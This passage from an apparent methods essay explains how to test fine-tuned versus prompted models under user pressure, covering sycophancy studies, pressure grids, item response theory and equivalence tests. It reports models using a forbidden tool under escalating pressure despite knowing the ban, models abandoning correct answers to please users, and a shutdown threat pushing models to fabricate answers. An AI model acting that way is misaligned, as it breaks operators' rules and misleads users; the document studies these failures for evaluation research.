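In the last column, the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, such as one about enabling direct access to logs rather than forcing an escalation of privileges. The system prompt still forbade the tool and described the consequences. When asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use it. A prompted model's ability to repeat an instruction is therefore poor evidence that it will follow the instruction under pressure.

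Some of the increase may come from having more chances to fail. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of scenarios before the first message. If it had the same 4.7% chance in each of the 13 stages of a run, from the opening task to the twelfth message, it would use the tool in 1 − 0.953¹³, or 46.5%, of runs, close to the measured 46.1%. This doesn't prove that the escalation had no effect, since a constant chance is a rough assumption and some scenarios are more likely to lead to forbidden tool use than others. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives only 39%, about half the measured figure, so rising pressure explains that result much more convincingly.

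A control with twelve neutral reminders would show how much of each increase comes from repetition. The running example needs a similar control, in which the user repeats the question several times without disagreeing. If an arm changes its answer as often in this control as when the user objects, its answers are unstable and the objections have little effect.

### Whether pressure forms a single scale

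The order of difficulty can differ between arms, even though numbering the levels from 1 to 6 suggests that level 5 is harder than level 3 for all of them. If one model gives in to experts and another to expressions of doubt, the choice of levels can decide which arm looks stronger.

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) found this kind of reversal in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*. They tested 19 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on 770 statements about the climate. For each statement, the model had to choose which of four confidence levels a US government assessment had assigned to it. The user pushed for the level furthest from the correct one by stating a belief, questioning the model's rating or citing other researchers.

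With no pressure or supporting evidence, Mistral-7B chose the correct level for 52.9% of the statements. When the user cited other researchers, its accuracy fell to 4.3%. The same appeal lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only from 31.8% to 28.3%, but a sceptical challenge cut it to 14.7%. A test that used only appeals to researchers would have made Llama look robust.

A small drop under pressure can also mean that a model barely responds to its input. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2% both without pressure and when the user cited researchers. A model that always answered "high" would have scored 53.9%, because that was the correct answer for 415 of the 770 statements. Koneru and colleagues don't report whether Gemma-3-270M did this, but its stable score isn't evidence of good judgement.

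When the user cited researchers, adding a summary of the evidence to the prompt raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 4.3% to 38.1% but lowered Gemma-3-12B's from 26.9% to 16.6%. Adding a description of gaps in the research lowered Gemma's accuracy further, to 11.7%. Anyone who adds background facts to a baseline prompt therefore has to test that version under pressure, since the added facts may give the model reasons to agree with the user.

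Koneru and colleagues used a single template for each type of pressure, so some of the differences between types may come from the wording of the templates. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, measured the effect of wording. Two of them each wrote six one-message challenges before seeing any replies. They compared these twelve challenges with a standard one, using only questions that a model had first answered correctly in two different wordings.

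On average, the models adopted the false answer less often under the new challenges than under the standard one. The rate was 13.2 percentage points lower for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22.3 points lower for Llama 3.2 3B and 29.0 points lower for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For Qwen, individual challenges ranged from 22.2 points below the standard one to 8.3 points above it. Each model had only 23 to 37 usable questions, so the figures for single challenges are imprecise. Still, each writer's challenges averaged below the standard one for all three models.

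Researchers should therefore treat wordings as a sample, just as they treat questions. If the behaviour rate varies between wordings with a true standard deviation of 8 points, a result from one wording has a standard error of 8 points as an estimate for that type of pressure, however many questions the researchers use. The error falls to 4 points with four wordings and to 2 with sixteen. Using the same wordings for both arms cancels the part of the error that affects them equally.

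In a much larger experiment, the user's choice of argument hardly mattered. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, put 200 questions to eight current models with their reasoning modes switched off. Each model first answered without pressure. The user then sent three more messages pushing for a wrong answer or for agreement with an opinion. The wording of the push was the same in all 13 conditions, but 12 of them added an introduction before it, such as an appeal to authority, a false memory of an earlier agreement or an expression of despair.

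The models adopted the user's position by the end of 15.0% of conversations under plain repetition, 12.9% under fallacious arguments and 13.2% under emotional appeals. Yang and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression that predicted this outcome from the kind of question, the language model and the kind of pressure. Its McFadden *R*², a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than assuming one constant rate, was 0.523. Removing the kind of question lowered *R*² by 0.485, removing the language model by 0.139 and removing the kind of pressure by 0.009. These drops add up to more than 0.523 because removing a factor also removes its interactions with the other factors.

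The two findings on wording are compatible. Dutta and his co-authors rewrote the entire challenge, while Yang and colleagues changed only what came before the demand. Yang's team also tested mostly much larger models. This suggests that changing only the arguments before a demand is a weak test, at least for large models, and that researchers should vary the demand too.

The difficulty of checking the user's claim had a far greater effect. Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of logic puzzles with the same clues but different questions, then calculated the fewest clues needed to refute the user's answer. The models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough, and in 48.0% when they needed to combine 12 or 16. Each pressure level should therefore use the same questions or sets of equal difficulty, because researchers could otherwise mistake an effect of difficulty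 for an effect of pressure.

Many of these failures happened when the model did not reliably know the answer. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they could not. At maximum reasoning effort, the two models that Yang and colleagues tested never gave in on a reasoning question. All arms in the running example should therefore have comparable reasoning settings, or the test may show only that one arm had more opportunity to check its work.

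The number of turns doesn't provide a common scale either. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, among the conversations that ended with the model adopting the user's position, the model first did so right after the first objection in 84.0% and after the third in only 6.6%. A model that kept its position through one objection would usually keep it through two more.

Models fail immediately in some situations and only after several messages in others. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, sent nine scripted scenes of four messages each to 60 models. When a user asked for a false doctor's note, 94% of the failures came in the first reply. When a user planned to quit work and trade shares, every failure came in the third or fourth reply. In a scene about leaving nursing school, about four-fifths of the failures came in the third reply, after the user asked whether the model could just be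 happy for them.

That third message increases the pressure, but it also changes what the user wants from advice to encouragement. Many models warned the user twice and then apologised for the warnings. Parikh counts this as giving way but acknowledges that a reasonable person might do the same. The running example avoids most of this ambiguity because its answers are either right or wrong.

Spreading the same arguments over several turns can change their effect. Dutta and colleagues had the user present arguments either one at a time or all in the last message. Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the false answer 27.3 points more often when the arguments came one at a time. The other two models showed no clear difference.

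An informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026 tested eight models under five system prompts, measuring how often they refused to make up answers to questions about invented places. The refusal rate fell sharply at a threshold, rather than gradually as the author had expected. It was 87.6% with an ordinary prompt and 90.7% with one that encouraged the models to try. It fell to 64.7% when the prompt demanded direct answers and forbade the models to say they didn't know. A stronger version of that demand lowered it to 53.7%, and adding a threat of shutdown lowered it only slightly further, to 51.5%.

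The author concluded that one instruction, the ban on admitting ignorance, works like a switch. The 26-point drop supports this, although the further 11-point drop at the next level suggests that intensity also matters. The pattern differed on a smaller set of medical, legal and technical questions, where the threat of shutdown lowered the rate from 70.5% to 44.8%. Those figures are uncertain because the experiment's two scoring methods barely agreed on them. It is also debatable whether a ban is a higher level of pressure, because it prohibits the behaviour the test measures, whereas encouraging a model to answer leaves it free to admit ignorance.

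A grid of separate conditions is safer than a single ladder of increasing pressure. In the running example, three types of objection, two intensities, and either one turn or four would give twelve combinations. With several wordings for each combination, researchers can see whether an arm is weak against one type of objection or all of them. With 300 questions, the grid takes 3,600 conversations per arm if each question appears once in every combination. Researchers can still publish a six-level summary, as long as they include the results for the full grid.

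### Fair pressure for every arm

The fine-tuned model and the prompted model should receive the same messages. A fixed script guarantees this, but its later messages may not fit the replies. For example, the scripted user may complain that an explanation is missing when the model has just given one. A user simulated by another language model can respond naturally, but it may put more pressure on one model than on the other. Scripted messages are better for the main comparison, and a simulated user can be used to check whether the result holds in more natural conversations.

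Researchers should also compare the arms on questions that both answer reliably without pressure. A general model will probably answer more questions correctly than the narrow model, and some of its extra correct answers may be unreliable. Dutta and colleagues had this problem with three sizes of Qwen 3.5, which qualified on 97, 241 and 287 questions, so for direct comparisons they used the 78 on which all three qualified. In the running example, researchers can find suitable questions by asking each one several times without pressure.

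Every level of pressure should also include conversations in which the user is right and pushes just as hard. Without such conversations, Dutta and colleagues would have missed the main drawback of a remedy they tested. Whenever a model reversed its answer, their procedure asked the question again in two fresh conversations and used the new answer only if the two agreed. Cases in which a model stuck with a false answer fell from 2 in 200 to 0. On a separate set in which the user offered a genuine correction, correct final answers fell from 163 in 200 to 0, because the fresh conversations did not include the evidence for the correction.

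Training conversations prepare the narrow model for particular kinds of pressure. If they include users who falsely claim to be professors, the baseline prompt may warn about such claims, explain how to respond, and include some of the same conversations as examples. Otherwise, the comparison would partly measure which model had been prepared for the test. If the training data contain no pressure but the prompt warns about it, the prompted model has the advantage, and researchers should either add conversations with such pressure to the training data or report the difference.

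Researchers should withhold some types of pressure from both the narrow model and the prompted baseline during development. Suppose they develop both using repeated objections and claims of authority. On new questions with these types of pressure, the narrow model keeps 85% of its answers and the prompted baseline keeps 74%. On held-out types, such as sunk-cost arguments or false memories of an earlier agreement, they keep 72% and 70%. The narrow model's lead shrinks from 11 points to 2, which suggests that much of its advantage came from learning to recognise particular objections. People who have not seen the development cases should write the held-out ones to make accidental overlap less likely.

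Latent pressure, in which the user never asks for agreement, is a useful type of pressure to hold out. For instance, the user might mention having taught the wrong answer to students for ten years and then ask the question. A prompt that lists suspicious phrases would probably not help here, and neither would training that only taught the model to resist the words "I think you're wrong". For a narrow model trained to hold a persona, the held-out types might include indirect invitations to break character.

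Researchers also have to decide where in the input to put the pressure. Sehwag and colleagues put the rules in the system prompt and the pressure in later messages. Yang and colleagues used no system prompt, and Parikh gave every model the same short one, so neither experiment shows how well a carefully prompted model would have done. In the forum experiment, the pressure was in the system prompt.

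Putting the pressure in the system prompt is a problem for a prompted baseline, whose own instructions belong there too. If the pressure replaces those instructions, the researchers are testing the parent model without its prompt. If they add the pressure to the existing instructions, the system prompt contains instructions both to keep correct answers and to agree with the customer. Training a model to put the system prompt above the user's messages doesn't resolve a conflict within the system prompt.

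A fair test of prompting should apply pressure through user messages or tool results. If the study also tests pressure from the system prompt, both arms should receive the same added text. The baseline should keep its full instructions, with the added text before them in half the cases and after them in the other half. A trained behaviour that persists when someone replaces the system prompt has a practical advantage, for example for a company whose customers write their own system prompts. Researchers can report that advantage separately.

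If the narrow model was trained with reinforcement learning, a random-reward control can replace the neutral-data control. It is trained on the same conversations, with the same settings and number of steps, but a coin toss determines whether each reply is rewarded. The rewards therefore don't teach it which replies are better, though training on its own replies may strengthen tendencies it already had.

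Suppose that, under strong pressure and with the same short prompt, the parent model keeps 40% of its answers, the random-reward control 50% and the narrow model 80%. Then 10 points of the narrow model's 40-point gain would come from the training process in general, and 30 from rewarding the right behaviour. Random rewards can push different runs in different directions, so the control needs several seeds.

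Scores on general ability do not reliably predict which general model will resist pressure best. In PropensityBench, use of the forbidden tool correlated at only about 0.10 with a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. However, Parikh found that models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index gave way less often, with rank correlations of −0.64 and −0.69 in two sets of scenes. A small pilot under pressure is a better way to choose the general model.

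### Summarising a pressure test

The table gives hypothetical results for the running example. It shows the percentage of correct answers that each arm keeps at six levels of pressure, with 300 separate conversations at each level.

| Level | What the user does | Prompted baseline | Narrow model | Narrow model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether the model is sure | 98 | 96 | −2 |
| 2 | Names a wrong answer | 95 | 95 | 0 |
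| 3 | Insists on the wrong answer | 84 | 92 | 8 |
| 4 | Adds that a professor agrees | 60 | 88 | 28 |
| 5 | Adds that their job depends on it | 41 | 81 | 40 |
| 6 | Repeats all of this over five messages | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Mean | | 68 | 87 | 19 |

The mean result is 68% for the prompted baseline and 87% for the narrow model. The results can also be summarised by the first level at which each arm falls below 80%, which is the fourth for the prompted baseline and the sixth for the narrow model.

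The narrow model has no advantage at the first two levels, which the means don't show. The baseline's 2-point lead at level 1 is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. The means also depend on which levels the researchers include. Without levels 5 and 6, the baseline would average 84% and the narrow model 93%, and the narrow model's lead would shrink from 19 points to about 9.

A simple mean gives all levels equal weight, although mild objections may be far more common. Suppose that 80% of real objections are at level 1, 10% at level 2, 5% at level 3, 3% at level 4 and 1% at each of levels 5 and 6. The weighted means are 94.6% and 95.1%, a difference of half a point. A company with such users might prefer the prompted model if it is cheaper to maintain, unless the rare failures under strong pressure are very damaging.

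The first level below 80% shows roughly where each arm starts to fail, but not how badly it fails afterwards. The prompted baseline drops to 30% and the narrow model only to 70%. The result also depends on the 80% cut-off. At 90%, the arms would fail at the third and fourth levels, just one level apart, and at 65% the narrow model would never fail.

Small sampling errors can also move the failure point. At level 5, the narrow model keeps 81% of its answers, with a standard error of 2.3 points. If that is its true rate, repeating the test on the same model would give a result below 80% about a third of the time, moving the reported failure point from level 6 to level 5.

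Two models can match on both summaries and still differ in an important way. A model that kept all its answers at the first five levels and 22% at the sixth would have the same 87% mean as the narrow model and would also first fall below 80% at level 6. But it would be better than the narrow model at the first five levels and much worse at the last.

The average pressure level at which failures occur is even more misleading, because it leaves out the runs in which a model never fails. In PropensityBench, o3 failed in 10.5% of scenarios under pressure, compared with 46.1% for GPT-4o. Yet o3 looks less resilient on this measure, because its failures came at an average level of 2.5 and GPT-4o's at 5.8.

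If all six levels belong to one continuing conversation, and a run ends when the model gives in, the percentages instead show the share of runs that have survived so far, so they can never rise. Dividing each percentage by the one before it gives the share of surviving runs that also survive the next level. For the prompted baseline, this share is 88% at level 3 and 71%, 68% and 73% at levels 4 to 6. Its overall percentage would keep falling after level 4 even though the later levels were no harder for the runs that reached them. For the narrow model, the shares at levels 4 to 6 are 96%, 92% and 86%, so each of these levels would be harder than the one before.

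Researchers also have to decide whether a model that gives in and later recovers has failed. Yang and colleagues found that models supported the user's position at some point after the first push in 16.5% of conversations, and at the end in 13.2%. A later correction doesn't help a user who has already acted on the first concession, so a test of single decisions should count any concession as a failure. In a long tutoring conversation, the final answer may matter more.

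The full curve, with a confidence interval at every level, lets readers calculate whichever summary they need. Researchers should still choose their main summary before seeing the results. A weighted mean suits a claim about ordinary use, if the weights come from real conversations. If one serious failure could do great harm, the lowest rate across all types of pressure is more useful.

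## When a behaviour is too easy or too hard to be informative

At the mildest level of pressure in the last table, the prompted baseline kept 98% of its correct answers and the narrow model kept 96%. With scores this close to 100%, neither arm had much room to do better than the other, which is called a ceiling effect. In a floor effect, the test is so hard that every arm scores near zero.

Ceiling effects are common even in well-known tests. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, give the example of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which Claude Opus scored 91.3% and Qwen Plus 90.4%. On the harder SuperGPQA, the gap was over 20%. SuperGPQA also covers many more subjects, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

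Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap. By this measure, 29 of the 60 could barely separate the top models, if at all. The exact count depends on an unusual choice in the formula, which uses the square root of the number of questions and so treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. When the team used the full number, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% remained in the same one of five saturation categories.

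### Why cases near 50% tell the most

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for exams, explains why easy cases tell researchers so little. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each language model an ability θ and each test case a difficulty β. The probability of passing is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ)).

Fisher information measures how much one result helps to estimate θ. It is the square of the rate at which *p* changes with θ, divided by the variance of a pass-or-fail result:

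*I* = (d*p*/dθ)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *p*).

The last step works because, in the Rasch model, the pass probability changes with θ at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). Information per case peaks at 0.25, when the model passes half the time, and falls to 0.09 at a pass rate of 90% and about 0.02 at 98%. Estimating θ with a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 cases at a pass rate of 50%, 278 at 90%, and 1,276 at 98%.

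Real differences between arms shrink faster than chance variation as pass rates approach 100%. Raising θ by 1 lifts a pass rate of 50% to 73%, but a pass rate of 98% only to 99.3%. The gain is 18 times smaller near the ceiling, while the standard error is less than 4 times smaller. The best cases for separating two arms have a difficulty between the arms' abilities, where one arm might pass 35% of the time and the other 65%.

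Wang and colleagues built a test of resistance to sycophancy on this principle. They combined 1,080 questions with 47 ways of making them harder, such as a persuasive rebuttal, and ran nine open models 40 times on each case. They kept the 416 cases that at least one model passed in 20 to 80% of its runs.

The test had trouble placing a model more resistant than any of the nine. On all 416 cases, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had an estimated ability of 3.13, compared with 2.18 for the highest of the nine. A shorter adaptive test, which chooses each case based on the results so far, gave an estimate of only 1.78. After the team added 50 cases near this model's limit, the two estimates were closer, at 2.96 and 2.35. Researchers therefore need to repeat their screening when a stronger general model appears, even if the cases worked well before.

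Some cases also separate models more sharply than others. The two-parameter version of item response theory gives each case a discrimination parameter *a*, and the case's information becomes *a*²*p*(1 − *p*). Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted this version to six safety tests in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. On one of them, a set of 1,000 adversarial conversations, 67 of 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

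The raw scores already separated the two ends of that range. A model with a score of 0.957 gave 43 unsafe replies, and one with 0.999 gave a single unsafe reply. Any ranking of models with one and two unsafe replies depends on very few results, and a better formula can't replace the missing hard cases. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that the difficulty and discrimination of a case depend on which models they tested.

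### Small differences near the ceiling

Suppose that the prompted baseline keeps 97% of its answers and the narrow model 99%, on 200 independent cases per arm. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.97 × 0.03/200 + 0.99 × 0.01/200) = 0.014,

or 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 2-point difference therefore runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the arms could be equally good. But the difference could also be important, because the baseline's odds of failing (0.03/0.97) are three times the narrow model's (0.01/0.99).

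These percentages reflect only eight failures, six by the baseline and two by the narrow model. If both arms were equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance almost 30% of the time. Researchers would need about 765 cases per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the arms scored near the middle of the scale, at 36% and 64%, their odds would differ by the same factor, but about 49 cases per arm would be enough.

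The formula breaks down completely when an arm never fails, because it then gives a standard error of zero. A better approach is to find the failure rate *f* at which a run of *n* cases without any failures would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

An arm that passes all 300 test cases could still have a failure rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar conversations. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. It is higher if the cases are not independent, for example if they are 30 versions of the same ten questions.

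### Screening behaviours before the comparison

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check that a test is neither too easy nor too hard for comparing models, and researchers can do this with a small pilot on development cases. The pilot should answer four questions:

1. Does the model already show the behaviour without a prompt?
2. Does a one-line instruction bring it near the ceiling?
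3. Does it stay there at the strongest pressure?
4. Is the headroom larger than the smallest difference the test can detect?

The table shows hypothetical pilot results for a parent model, as percentages.

| Behaviour | No prompt | One-line instruction | One-line instruction, strongest pressure | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the user's language | 99 | 99 | 99 | Leave it out of the main comparison |
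| Ends every reply with a question | 3 | 99 | 99 | Report that a short prompt is enough |
| Stays in the role of a ship's cook | 0 | 96 | 71 | Compare the arms under pressure |
| Keeps a correct answer | 35 | 52 | 22 | Compare the arms at every level of pressure |
| States the exact length of its reply in advance | 1 | 2 | 1 | Check the scoring, then try an easier version |

Running the parent model without a prompt shows whether it already had the behaviour before fine-tuning. If a narrow model replies in the user's language 99% of the time and its parent does too, that rate is not evidence that the training worked. The general model should also be run without its prompt, so that the prompt isn't credited with behaviour the model already had.

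The one-line instruction helps separate behaviours the model lacks by default from behaviours that are hard to prompt. Few assistants end every reply with a question, but most would probably do it if asked. A low score with one line is much weaker evidence that a behaviour is hard to prompt than a high score is that it's easy, because a tuned prompt might still reach the ceiling. A low score only means that the behaviour is worth a proper prompt search.

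Without the pressure check, researchers would discard some of the most informative behaviours. The ship's cook role seems almost solved at 96%, but the score falls to 71% when users try hard to make the model drop it. A screen without pressure would also have rejected PropensityBench for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rarely used the forbidden tool until the pressure messages began.

When the prompted baseline rarely fails, a small test may not show a significant difference even if the narrow model is perfect. Suppose the narrow model never fails and the best prompted baseline fails 5 of 200 cases. If the two were equally good, all five failures would still come from the same model 6.25% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. With six failures, this chance drops to about 3%. Because the number of failures also varies by luck, the baseline needs a true failure rate of about 4% for the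 perfect model to have an 80% chance of a significant lead on 200 cases. If the baseline passes 97% or 98% of cases, the researchers should add cases, find harder ones or give up on showing a difference.

Researchers need to choose the thresholds for all of these checks before they see how the narrow model performs. Otherwise, they could reserve the label "too easy" for behaviours on which the prompted model wins.

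### When an easy behaviour still matters

A behaviour that a short prompt produces reliably is a poor test of which arm is better, but it can show whether training is worthwhile. If a one-line prompt produces the behaviour 99% of the time even under strong pressure, most companies have no reason to fine-tune a model for it. Akhtar and colleagues similarly argue that when a valid benchmark stops separating the best models because they have all mastered the task, the saturation is good news.

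Leaving out results for behaviours that are too easy or too hard would mislead readers. A team might test 20 behaviours, find that short prompts handle 15 of them, and report only the five on which training did better. Each of the five comparisons could be accurate, but the paper would suggest that training usually beats prompting. The number of behaviours the team screened out and their scores belong in the results.

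Easy behaviours still matter if rare failures cause serious harm. A tutor that abandons one correct answer in 100 may be acceptable, but an assistant that changes correct drug doses at that rate is not. Researchers need roughly 1,100 cases per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.1%. To put an upper limit of 0.1% on a single arm's failure rate, they need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

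Harder cases produce more failures per run, so researchers can compare the arms with fewer runs. But these cases don't give the failure rate in ordinary use unless researchers know how often ordinary users produce them.

### Why researchers should not keep only the failed cases

Creating headroom by running the prompted model once and keeping the cases it failed can let in cases it usually passes, because a model often passes a case on one run and fails it on the next. A case that the prompted model passes 90% of the time still has a 10% chance of entering the test.

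For example, a prompted model might pass each of 800 cases 90% of the time and each of another 200 cases 20% of the time, for an overall pass rate of 76%. In one run, it would fail about 80 of the easier cases and 160 of the harder ones. If researchers kept only those 240 failed cases, a third of them would be cases the model usually passes. On a second run, it would pass about 104 of the 240, or 43%. If researchers compared its score of zero from the selection run with another model's score from a fresh run, even an exact copy of the prompted model would appear to lead by about 43 points.

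In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often chance results can be mistaken for gains from training. They ran an untrained model, Qwen3-8B, 128 times on each problem from a mathematics competition, and it never solved 25 of them. In another 128 runs per problem, it solved seven of those 25. A common method of detecting new abilities would have wrongly counted all seven as gains from training. Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the false gains averaged 17.6%.

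Requiring at least two correct answers before counting a gain seemed to fix the problem in the original comparison, but false gains still averaged 5.8% over the 110 comparisons. Xu and colleagues then pooled 1,408 runs of the untrained model on each problem to give the trained models a much firmer baseline. Large real gains can still show up under this stricter check. Of 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times, training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11, while three methods of training the model on its own answers improved 0 to 2.

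Chance causes a larger share of failures on some tasks than on others. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) is a set of 200 questions for models that use a scientific simulator. For 59% of them, GPT-5.1 was right on some of its four runs and wrong on others. Errors were much more persistent in *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage processing with two sets of documents for each question. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong with one set if it had got it wrong, rather than right, with the other. A single failure is therefore stronger evidence about a case in the mortgage test than in the simulator test, but researchers won't know how persistent a model's errors are until they repeat some runs.

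The remedy is to screen cases on one set of runs, then test every arm again and score only the new runs. Repeated runs give a usable estimate of a case's pass rate because that rate seems to be fairly stable. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) found that it hardly changed across five sessions with the same model, apart from sampling noise. If researchers run the prompted model ten times on each case and keep only the cases that it fails at least five times, a case with a 90% pass rate has about a 1 in 600 chance of being selected.

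This removes the effect of lucky and unlucky runs, but the selected cases can still favour one model. Suppose the narrow model also passes 800 cases 90% of the time and 200 cases 20% of the time, but its weak cases are unrelated to the prompted model's. Both models have an overall pass rate of 76%. On the prompted model's 200 weak cases, the prompted model will score 20% and the narrow model 76%. The researchers would report a 56-point lead for the narrow model even though the two are equally good overall, and rerunning the cases would not correct the error.

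*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that removing the cases that are easy for a chosen model can make a test unfairly hard for other models built from the same pretrained model. In the running example, cases that the parent fails may also be unusually hard for the narrow model, because it was fine-tuned from that parent. A general model from another developer would then have an advantage over both.

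*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, checked for this bias by comparing models from the five families used to filter its questions with three models from other families. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by screening with models that are not in the comparison. If they have the resources, it is better to select types of case than individual cases. For example, if the prompted model often complies when a user falsely claims authority, they can write new cases of that type and test every arm on them. The new cases will not include the particular questions on which the prompted model happened to do badly.

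Even a fair screened set gives lower scores than ordinary cases would. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns that the pass rate on questions chosen for being informative may differ from the rate on the full benchmark. Researchers should therefore also report each arm's result on a random sample of unscreened cases.

### Behaviours that no arm shows

If the narrow model and every prompted model score near zero, the comparison cannot show whether training is better than prompting. It also doesn't support the impossibility claim, since training has not produced the behaviour either. A model with a low score may still be able to produce the behaviour occasionally. Xu and colleagues note that a model with no successes in 128 attempts could have a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

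Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the best models score alike but well below the ceiling. The cause may be the models' limits, random variation or a fault in the test. They cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, contained tests that rejected working solutions. In the running example, a judge might count any apology as giving in, and so fail a model that apologised but kept its answer. Researchers can check for such faults by writing replies that clearly deserve to pass and giving them to the judge.

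If the scoring works, the next step is to make the test easier or use a finer measure. For example, a test that checks whether a model withstands ten objections could instead record how many it withstands before giving in. One arm might last for six objections and the other for two, even though both fail the original test.

### Showing that two arms perform alike

Researchers who want to claim that training makes no difference need more than a nonsignificant result, because a small test will often miss a real gap. In an equivalence test, they instead assume that the arms differ by at least some margin *m* and check whether the data rule this out. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks separately that the difference is above −*m* and below +*m*. At the 5% level, the result supports equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those limits.

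If two arms score 97% and 99% on 200 cases each, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 4.3 points, so they count as equivalent with a 5-point margin but not with a 3-point one. A 5-point margin is hard to defend this close to the ceiling because it would treat failure rates of 3% and 7% as equivalent. When failures are serious, researchers should set the margin as a ratio of failure rates, for example by requiring that one arm fail no more than 1.5 times as often as the other.

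*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) applies TOST to a comparison like those in the running example, between GPT-4o mini and a narrow model of 1.5 billion weights trained to adjust sound settings in conversation. Listeners' ratings on a five-point scale differed by 0.115 on average, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The interval fits within the chosen margin of 0.25, so the paper calls the two models equivalent. With a margin of 0.2, the test would not have shown equivalence.

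Because the margin can decide the result, it needs a justification that does not depend on the data. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that, and also reported results for 5 and 7 points. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, used 10 points. Four of its models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, so they still counted as equivalent. It reported equivalence only for the 12 models that did not score near the floor, which is sensible because a model that scores zero in both languages will always appear equivalent.

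Equivalence usually takes more cases than researchers expect. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which needs less memory, performed as well as the original. None of them had stated a numerical margin in advance. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing the test requires this number of cases:

*n* = [(1.645 + 1.282) × *s*/*m*]².

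If both arms run on the same cases, *s* is the square root of the share of cases on which exactly one of them passes. If they run on separate cases, *s* is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is their common pass rate. Singh uses the same sample-size formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would be right if the test could fail on only one side. When the true difference is zero, the test can fail on either side, so Singh's sample sizes give only about a 60% chance of passing.

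If two arms each pass 85% of cases and disagree on 12%, a margin of 3 points requires about 1,140 shared cases or about 2,430 separate cases per arm. A margin of 1 point requires nine times as many. The 12% is the median disagreement Singh found between compressed models and their originals. A narrow model and a general model from another developer will probably disagree more often, which would increase the number of shared cases required.

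A company deciding whether to skip training can use a simpler test, because it doesn't matter to the company if the prompted model is better. It only has to rule out that the prompted model is worse by more than the margin. In the example with 97% and 99%, the prompted model could be up to 4.3 points worse at the one-sided 95% limit. Skipping training would be reasonable if the company could tolerate a loss of 5 points, but the company would need more test cases if it could tolerate only 3.

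## What published comparisons found

Few published comparisons include every arm and check described so far. Most still support some conclusion, though often a narrower one than their headlines suggest. None of the studies below supports the impossibility claim.

### Personas in small open models

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to hold 11 personas, one at a time, including a sarcastic, a poetic, a loving and a deliberately malicious one. This produced 33 narrow models, all with fewer than 10 billion weights.

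For each persona, the team wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing traits such as a willingness to tease the user gently. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution in its system prompt and answered a set of questions in character. The small model answered the same questions without such instructions, and the team then used DPO to train it to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the team trained it on those too. The two stages used about 14 million tokens of training data for each narrow model.

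The main test compared four arms on 500 prompts not used in training: the parent with a system prompt, the parent with activation steering, the narrow model after DPO alone, and the fully trained narrow model. Each arm then answered the same prompts again with one of eight instructions added. Some instructions were to ignore any role-play or to answer as the model normally would, and others were to use a neutral style.

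For each parent, the team trained a small classifier on answers given without the extra instructions, to recognise which of the 11 personas an answer came from. They then ran it on answers given with those instructions, 44,000 for each arm of each parent. The score was F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a persona's answers and rarely assigns other answers to that persona.

The fully trained models kept their personas best on average across the three parent models. The prompted models often reverted to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering preserved the personas much better than prompting did on Llama and Gemma, but it did poorly on Qwen.

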